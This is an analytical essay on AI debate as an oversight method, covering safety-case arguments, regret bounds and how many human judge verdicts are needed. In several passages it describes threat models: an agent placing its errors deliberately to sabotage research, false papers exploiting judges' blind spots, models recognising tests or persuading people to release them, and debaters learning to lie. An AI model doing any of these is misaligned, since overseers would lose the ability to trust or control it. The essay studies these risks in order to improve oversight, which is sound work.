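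A system that chooses where its errors fall can also do more damage at the same error rate. Suppose a caterer answers 10,000 questions a year, and a wrong answer to any of 100 of them could kill a guest. If the caterer makes one random error a year, a dangerous one happens about once a century. A malicious caterer could make a dangerous one every year and still make only one error a year. UK AISI raises the same problem in its research agenda. Standard learning theory treats failures as random draws from the data, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced model controls where they fall.

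Buhl and colleagues allow for part of this by assuming that every error leads to the worst outcome the agent could cause. They also suggest that people may be less likely to misjudge serious errors than trivial ones, in which case the errors left after training would be mostly harmless. There is little evidence for or against this. Serious errors could remain, because training removes the errors that judges notice and a serious error can be hard to notice.

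### What continued training can fix

An agent's error rate may rise in deployment because the questions it receives change. If a caterer's system trains on French menus and the kitchen switches to Thai food, the system will make mistakes about satay until it learns from the new menus. In the sketch, debates evaluate every answer and action, and the company regularly retrains the agent with the same rewards as before.

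The idea comes from Paul Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). A setting is low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour over long periods matters. Let r be the largest loss one decision can cause, T the number of decisions, and k the number of decisions made before training catches up. (Christiano writes ρ for r, but ρ already stands for stability here.) The goal is to keep regret, the total loss compared with an aligned system, within O(rk√T). Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows.

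To see where the bound comes from, let U_t(y) be the expected value of answering y at step t and then behaving as an aligned system would forever after. Let y_t be the actual answer and y*_t the aligned one. The total regret is then the sum of the single-step losses,

Σ_t [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)].

When k = 1, ordinary gradient-based training keeps this sum within O(r√T) if the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped). Neural networks have non-convex loss functions, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect a similar bound for them.

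His argument also assumes a perfect objective. With rewards from debate, Buhl and colleagues suggest a bound of

O(rk√T + rε′T).

The second term grows in proportion to T. If r = k = 1 and ε′ = 1/10,000, then, ignoring constant factors, the first term is 1,000 and the second is 100 after a million decisions. Both are 10,000 after 100 million decisions, and the second is ten times the first after ten billion. So retraining can limit the loss from drift, but the average loss may never fall below rε′. Retraining with the same rewards can't correct a systematic error such as the judge's belief about marzipan.

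Even a low-stakes setting can end badly. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", each too hard for people to understand. Retraining would stop this only if the judge recognised that something was wrong.

### When one mistake is enough

If a single decision could destroy everything at stake, r is as large as the total, and a regret bound of rk√T is larger than the greatest possible loss. Average regret that falls to zero doesn't rule out catastrophe either. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent at the first decision and falls as 1/√t, reaching 1 in 10,000 at the ten-thousandth. The chance of getting through all 10,000 decisions is about 14 per cent, and it tends to zero as the number of decisions grows.

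*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore requires the total regret, not just the average, to go to zero. The agent can ask a mentor what to do. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any agent that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones.

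*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), illustrates why some such help is necessary with an agent that has two untried actions. One leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward, and the agent can't learn which is which without risking the bad one. Researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, that it knows enough in advance, or that someone can advise it.

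Relying on a reset of the datacentre assumes that the agent's mistakes can be undone. A reset reverses whatever the agent did to the computers inside, but not what the company does after reading the paper. Advice is also harder to get than in Plaut and colleagues' examples, where a doctor oversees an AI surgeon. Their guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it allows for the mentor's own mistakes. Those mistakes matter here because people can't reliably judge the agent's work unaided, which is why developers turn to debate.

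Buhl and colleagues accept that premises 3 and 4 fail in high-stakes settings. They suggest applying the training to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out, and UK AISI's agenda suggests averaging over many outputs instead of relying on one. Averaging works well against scattered errors, but an agent that chooses its errors could give the same wrong answer every time.

### How many errors would sabotage take?

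The defence of premise 4 is that sabotaging research from inside this datacentre would take many bad actions. The agent's only legitimate way to affect the world is its paper. A second model, trained to find untrue claims, debates the paper n times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. But a false paper that relied on a blind spot of the judge could pass all n debates. Buhl and colleagues expect threat modelling to show that the agent can't produce such a paper, but they haven't done the modelling.

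They also list ways that Z could be smaller than it looks, or that errors could add up. Online training may make the agent more capable, so it needs fewer bad actions. The agent could mislead people over a long period with statements that are technically true. Separate runs might coordinate despite the resets, because the same underlying system produces them all.

A commenter on UK AISI's post doubted that the set-up would survive, since the models might persuade someone to let them out. One of the sketch's authors agreed that premise 4 was "the weakest part" and said they had spent less time on it because they ultimately wanted an argument for high-stakes settings. The author also expected a period in which other safeguards could contain such risks while debate caught subtler sabotage.

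Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases for AI alignment more generally. They argue that a safety case should start from the possible hazards and an acceptable level of risk, and should cover the system's whole life from the first design decisions. Buhl and colleagues do name three threats (sabotage, malicious code and escape), but they analyse only sabotage and do not give values for ε and Z.

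Those values are hard to get by testing finished systems. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models tested as coding assistants in an AI lab. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, and even that would establish little about a model that could recognise a test.

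Using AI agents for alignment research is becoming less hypothetical. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against problems such as deception, and the best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Public benchmarks could measure success on these problems, which makes them easier than the research that debate is meant to supervise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

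Buhl, Pfau and Irving returned to automated research in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, written with Aleksandr Bowkis. They still think online learning is a promising way to counter drift. But they argue that alignment research lacks the safe feedback that lets other sciences correct their mistakes, because a company may deploy a dangerous model before it discovers that its safety assessment was wrong. An agent may take thousands of actions to produce that assessment, and most errors in those actions may be harmless, but Z may be 1 for the final question of whether the next model is safe to deploy.

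## What experiments on human judges can establish

Experimenters can give human judges questions and count the wrong answers, because the judges have no reason to hide their mistakes. A finished AI system, by contrast, may behave well only because it recognises a test. The conclusions experimenters can draw from the count depend on where the questions come from. Ordinary sampling statistics apply most directly when the questions come from a natural distribution, such as the ingredients in a shelf of cookbooks.

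### Thirty thousand verdicts without a mistake

Suppose the judge is wrong about a share e of the ingredients, and an experimenter draws n of them at random. The judge gets all n right with probability (1 − e)^n, which is below 5 per cent if e is larger than about 3/n. So after n correct verdicts in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is at most about 3/n. Prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4 and three splits tolerates an error rate of roughly 1 in 10,000, and showing that a judge meets this limit takes about 30,000 verdicts without a mistake. For a fixed procedure with 1,000 questions, the limit is 1 in 6,000, and showing that a judge meets it takes about 18,000.

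Every mistake makes the test longer:

| Mistakes found | Verdicts needed to show an error rate of at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 |

A judge who only just meets the limit would have a 5 per cent chance of passing the shortest test, which requires 30,000 right answers in a row. Even a judge who is ten times better, with one mistake in 100,000, would pass only 74 per cent of the time.

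The human time is affordable. At one minute per ingredient, 30,000 verdicts take 500 hours, or $9,000 at the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid the judges of their detective debates. If the two kinds of error matter differently, as they do when Alice writes the argument, the experimenter needs 30,000 ingredients with nuts, to measure how often the judge misses them, and another 30,000 without, which doubles the time and cost.

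An experiment can collect 30,000 verdicts by having 100 people each answer the same 300 questions, which is easier than finding 30,000 different questions. But a false belief that everyone shares will affect either all 100 answers to a question or none of them. The sample size for shared mistakes is therefore 300, and a perfect score shows only that such mistakes affect at most 1 per cent of questions.

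A perfect score on 30,000 cookbook ingredients would establish very little about a judge's accuracy in debates. In the menu debate, the ingredients that the judge gets wrong come up in Bob's questions at least 275 times as often as in cookbooks. The judge would need more than 8 million verdicts without a mistake on cookbook ingredients alone to establish an error rate of 1 in 10,000 on Bob's questions.

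### Verdicts on whole debates

In published experiments with human judges, participants usually read a whole debate and decide which side is right. In the later theorems, the judge answers one small question and the rules of the protocol determine the winner, so the experiments don't measure how accurately people would do the judge's task in those theorems.

Carro and colleagues summarise the early history. The first tests used short debates, which did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) then gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate between language models also helped in this setting, and that optimising the debaters to be persuasive increased the benefit.

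More recent experiments use topics on which judges already hold beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited as judges 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o debated claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Over 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. In 448 sessions with a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time, it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

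In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each person judged only one debate or consultation. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 had three turns each, of at most 100 words. After a debate, 57.6 per cent of verdicts were right, while accuracy after a consultation stayed near one half. The debate figure is consistent with 53 right verdicts from 92 judges, so the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Judges who felt sure were right more often, but not often enough to rely on. About a quarter of the verdicts came with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and a quarter of those were wrong.

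In the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, which involved no debate, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received research advice from the same model. Those with the advice were right on 73 per cent of the questions and those without it on 74 per cent, so both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

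The table compares these studies with the detective debates of Liu and colleagues. The last column shows the largest share of questions that could still mislead everybody, at 95 per cent confidence, if every verdict in a study had been right. This assumes that each study's questions are a random sample.

| Subject | People | Different questions | Result | Limit on shared mistakes after a perfect score |
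|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 68 | 121 | 29.9% wrong after debate | 2.4% |
| Little-known science | 507, in five conditions | 100 | 42.4% wrong after debate | 3.0% |
| Detective stories | 369 | 4 | Verdicts shift 8.6 points towards the manipulated side | 53% |
| Law, surgery and Lojban, no debate | 106 | 48 | 26–27% wrong | 6.1% |

None of these studies could have confirmed an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and their designers had other aims. A power analysis in *Confirmation bias* estimated that 106 participants would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 percentage points. A study of that size is enough to compare two ways of helping judges, but to apply the theorems, a developer would have to know the judge's error rate to within about a hundredth of a percentage point.

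The 29.9 per cent error rate in the COVID-19 debates is about 3,000 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 and about 1,800 times the limit of 1 in 6,000. Those limits apply to small questions, which should be easier to judge than a whole debate, but a rough conversion is possible. Suppose a verdict depends on a series of small judgements, each independently wrong with probability 1 in 10,000, and any mistake reverses the verdict. It would then take about 3,500 judgements to produce a 29.9 per cent error rate, far more than a three-round debate contains. So either people are wrong much more often than 1 in 10,000 on the small judgements, or most of their errors come from combining those judgements, a step that follows fixed rules in the theorems.

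### When a high score comes from deference

Judges can also score well without judging the model's answers. *Confirmation bias* re-examines a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers, and people did best when they asked the model nothing. This suggests that many of them gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works only if the model is usually honest.

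Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge who believes whatever the AI system tells her will do very well with today's mostly truthful models, yet provides no oversight. They propose measuring how much more reward an AI system would get for arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. If the judge gives a truthful system's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying system's answer a probability of 0.6, the difference in reward is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. In their small test, with 100 questions and an AI judge, debate produced a larger difference than the other protocols.

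When two identical debaters speak at the same time, this measure is equivalent to the judge's accuracy, so it doesn't change the results of such debates, but it does change the comparison with a single adviser. It is also closer to the theorems, which compare the rewards of honest and dishonest strategies. Its weakness is that the experimenter has to tell a model to lie, and that model may lie less skilfully than one rewarded for lying in training. The human studies have the same weakness. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a fixed statement to defend and did no training, and they accept that their results concern average performance rather than the worst claims a debater could reach.

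### Small questions with marked errors

No published experiment appears to have measured how often people are wrong about the small questions the theorems rely on. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the material for such an experiment, in five datasets of questions with long worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields. Most of the flawed solutions come with an expert's account of where the error is or what is wrong. In one dataset, experts labelled individual sentences, with 522 usable sentences about law, 1,218 about Lojban and 2,282 about surgery.

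An experimenter could show people one sentence at a time and ask whether it is correct. This task is much closer to the last round of a debate than judging six speeches is. If people judged 4,022 sentences without a mistake, the experiment would show an error rate of at most 1 in 1,340. The real limit would be weaker because sentences from the same solution often depend on the same fact.

Marked errors also help detect correct verdicts reached for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues note that most oversight research measures whether judges correctly accept or reject a solution, and far less measures whether they found the actual fault. Some of their example arguments correctly classify a program as working or faulty but don't correctly identify its errors. A judge who accepts such an argument is right about the program but wrong about the small question, much like the judge whose mistakes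 about 91 and 2 cancel out. A study that records only the final verdict would count her as correct.

A judge can reach the wrong verdict even after getting a right answer to a small question. In one informal test, an AI model wrote descriptions of three fictional continents, and two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each of 106 questions about them three times. A third copy acted as the judge. It couldn't read the descriptions, but it could check a statement by asking another model whether they supported it. The dishonest debater won 1.9 per cent of the debates when the judge had no checks, 8.8 per cent with one check, 9.4 per cent with two and 5.3 per cent with five. A smaller model was a worse judge throughout, and it also did worse with a few checks than with none.

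The transcripts suggested two reasons. Sometimes the checking model rejected a statement that was true or nearly true, which damaged the honest side's case. At other times the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater on the main question. With 20 checks, the dishonest debater won none of 39 debates, but this result is compatible with a true win rate of about 7 per cent.

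An experiment with free-form debates measures the judge's answers and her inferences together. Some theorems leave the inferences to fixed rules, so to test an assumption in one of them, an experiment would have to use those rules and record only the judge's answers.

### Separating noise from shared mistakes

To test whether a judge is right up to noise, an experimenter has to put the same question to many people.

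Two people per question are enough for a first look. Suppose each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are pure noise, both people are wrong about 1 per cent of the time. If instead one question in ten misleads everybody, both are wrong 10 per cent of the time. Most results will lie somewhere between, and a correlation describes where:

φ = (P(both wrong) − e²) / (e(1 − e)).

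The correlation φ between two judges' errors is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges always make the same mistakes. If each judge is wrong on 10 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 4 per cent, φ is 1/3. By a standard formula, a panel of m judges is equivalent to about m/(1 + (m − 1)φ) independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for a panel of nine AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and a panel of any size with that correlation is equivalent to at most 2.6. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent expected if the judges' errors were independent. Differences in question difficulty explained only a small part of the gap. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

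There is less evidence about people. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups by majority vote, the share of right answers rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. In groups of identical AI judges, those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Groups of different models showed the opposite pattern. All these groups were small, so we can infer little from them about a vote among a hundred people.

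A correlation is an average over questions, but the assumption is about each question. If 60 per cent of people wrongly think marzipan is free of nuts, it takes about 100 answers to be confident that the majority is wrong. Most questions need far fewer, provided that the experimenter knows the right answer. She could stop asking a question if the first five people all answer correctly, and use large panels only for questions that somebody gets wrong. If a question misleads 60 per cent of people, the first five would all answer correctly only about 1 per cent of the time, because 0.4⁵ is about 0.01.

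If the majority of judges were right on all 3,000 questions drawn at random from a source, it would be wrong on at most about 1 in 1,000 questions from that source. A developer could then use majority votes for ordinary questions with some confidence. The result wouldn't justify the assumption that the majority is right on every question.

Noisy answers create a further task in doubly-efficient debate, where the protocol compares Alice's forecast with the share of people who say yes. With the paper's constants and K = 1, the tolerance is 1/600. The usual formula for a poll at 95 per cent confidence is

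n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / (1/600)²,

where p is the true share. If people split evenly, n is about 346,000 answers to a single question. (The protocol needs more than this, because half of the tolerance has to cover errors in Alice's forecast.) If only 1 per cent say yes, about 14,000 answers are enough. The theorem bounds the largest gap on any question, so an experimenter who wanted to check the judge against it would have to repeat the poll for each question that M might ask. Even a perfect poll reveals only H's answer.

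### Who marks the answers

To measure a judge's error rate on the induced distribution, an experimenter would train the debaters, have them debate new questions, and collect the small question at the end of each debate. People would answer these small questions, and someone would have to know the right answers to score them. But Wei Dai objects that many of the questions that matter have no known answers.

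As a substitute, Irving suggested a panel of experts with plenty of time. If three experts each spent an hour on each of 30,000 questions, the work would take 90,000 hours, or about 45 working years. The panel would also make mistakes. Let D be the share of questions on which the judge and the panel disagree, and let q be the panel's error rate. The judge's error rate then lies between |D − q| and D + q. If the panel is wrong on one question in 1,000, a judge who always agrees with it is wrong just as often. To show that a judge errs on at most 1 question in 10,000, the experimenter needs a panel at least that accurate, but has no better panel to check it against.

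Consulting the experts only when ordinary judges disagree would be cheaper, but it would miss the mistakes that all the judges make. When the nine AI judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, and this method would have caught none of those errors.

Even careful answer keys contain doubtful entries. In one medical dataset from Recchia and colleagues, only 222 of 319 items met the experts' standard for being unambiguous and ready to use. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements from sources such as NASA and did not have specialists check them. One statement they count as true is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The ban covered only flights over land, and Concorde later served New York and Washington. A judge who knew this could reject the statement for a good reason and still be marked wrong. Such entries hardly matter when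 debate changes accuracy by 16 percentage points, but an answer key used to test for an error limit of 1 in 10,000 would have to be almost free of them.

The other substitute is a question whose answer the experimenter knows and the judge doesn't, as in the detective stories and the COVID-19 claims. These answers are much more reliable, but somebody had to find them first, so the questions can't be beyond every expert. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that a protocol may do well only in fields where right answers are available. Results on such questions therefore support a claim about harder questions only if the judge's errors have similar causes in both.

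### Debaters who keep changing

The induced distribution also changes whenever the developer retrains the debaters, and the old error rate then no longer applies.

Suppose the developer updates the debaters 20 times and wants to be 95 per cent confident that the judge meets the error limit of 1 in 10,000 after every update. Each test can then have at most a 0.25 per cent chance of passing a judge who exceeds the limit, which raises the number of faultless verdicts needed per update from 30,000 to 60,000. The 20 updates together require 1.2 million verdicts, each on a question with a reliable right answer. Keeping the debaters fixed would avoid the repeated tests, but the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues relies on training that continues during deployment.

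The arguments that judges hear clearly affect their error rate, but how far arguments could move it is uncertain. In 140 sessions of the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a judge started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3 per cent of these judges still gave the right answer afterwards. In debates, where an opponent could reply, judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 8.6 per cent of all sessions, compared with 22.9 per cent with a single adviser. An opponent therefore helps a great deal, but training could change how well the opponent does this.

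When judges become less accurate on harder questions, the cause matters as much as the amount. Recchia and colleagues distinguish between judges finding the debates harder to follow, without favouring dishonesty, and debaters increasingly winning with false arguments. Both lower accuracy, but debaters learn to lie only if false arguments win consistently. When errors are marked, an experimenter can see whether the winning debater pointed to a real fault or invented one. After each update, a developer could track how often winners invent faults, as an early warning, using far fewer than 60,000 verdicts.

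If human judges did well on the induced distribution, that would show only that they are reliable on the questions a particular pair of debaters raises. To cover more questions, the experimenter could freeze one debater, train several new opponents against it, and also test the judges on the questions those opponents raise.

### Searching for a mistake

No random sample can show that a judge is right on every question. If she is wrong about one question in a million, a test of 30,000 random questions has a 97 per cent chance of finding no errors, even though Bob needs only one question that she gets wrong.

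A deliberate search is much better at finding mistakes. Testers can train a debater against the judge, or pay people to look for ingredients that she gets wrong. A few answers are enough to refute worst-case correctness if they confirm one mistake about marzipan. If the testers find no mistakes, the strength of that evidence depends on how well they searched.

In the simplest case, testers show the judge n arguments for false claims and none fools her. Then, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 3/n of such arguments would fool her. A debater who produces k arguments of the same kind and submits the best one therefore succeeds with probability at most 3k/n. To keep that below 5 per cent, n has to be at least 60k, so if training lets the debater try a million arguments, people would have to judge 60 million. This assumes that the debater searches no more cleverly than the testers did.

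Liu and colleagues ran a small search of this kind when they screened their altered debates on AI judges. They then found an average shift in people's verdicts with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 percentage points, which is good evidence that these verdicts depend on more than the facts of the case. But the plan allowed only five judges for each of the 64 altered debates, too few to tell which debate misled people most. A debater in training would repeat whichever version worked best, so the average may understate the shift that training could produce.

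If the list of possible questions is short, an experimenter can test all of them instead of a sample. A kitchen that uses 5,000 ingredients could ask 100 people about each one, which would take 500,000 answers, or about 8,300 hours at one minute each. If experts also supplied the right answers, the kitchen could establish worst-case correctness for every menu it can cook. But a computer could then check any menu by looking up the experts' answers, without a debate or a judge.
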